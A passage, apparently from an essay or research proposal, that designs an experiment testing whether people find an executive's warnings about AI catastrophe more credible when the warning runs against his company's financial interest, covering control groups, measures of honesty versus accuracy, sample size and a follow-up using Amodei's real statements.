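The theory predicts that the company's interest will have opposite effects on the two statements, which two simpler ideas cannot explain. If people just find warnings more convincing than reassurance, the warning should be more persuasive whatever the company stands to gain. If they just distrust companies, the engineer should be the most persuasive in both columns. Comparing the executive with the engineer would also help to show whether surprise makes an executive more persuasive or predictability makes him less so.

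The researchers shouldn't assume that people draw the expected conclusion about the company's interests. A separate group should read only the description of the speaker and predict what he will say, as 79 of Wood's participants did for Jim. If half of them expect the company to give a warning that would cost it money, the description hasn't created the expectancy, and the researchers need to rewrite it before they go on.

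After reading the statement, the main participants should estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Then they should say whether they think the speaker believes what he said and, separately, whether he is in a position to judge the danger correctly. Asking about his motives first might make people more suspicious than they would otherwise have been. A final group should read about the proposed tests without any statement, to show what people think when nobody has tried to persuade them.

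Surveys that ask about honesty and accuracy separately can detect differences that a single question about trust would not. An executive who gives a warning that goes against his own interests could seem more honest without seeming more accurate, and some of the people who told Public First that AI leaders are sincere may see them that way.

The experiment would need about 2,350 people, or about 390 for each of the six combinations in the table, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. Public First interviewed almost that many people in three days.

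The result wouldn't show exactly how people respond to Amodei, because many already like or dislike him. People may also accept what they are told about an invented company's interests but dispute similar claims about Anthropic's. Researchers could repeat the experiment with his real words, telling one group that fear of AI helps Anthropic raise money and another that it encourages laws that would cost the company sales. Both accounts are partly true, but each group would read only one, so the researchers should give them the other afterwards.
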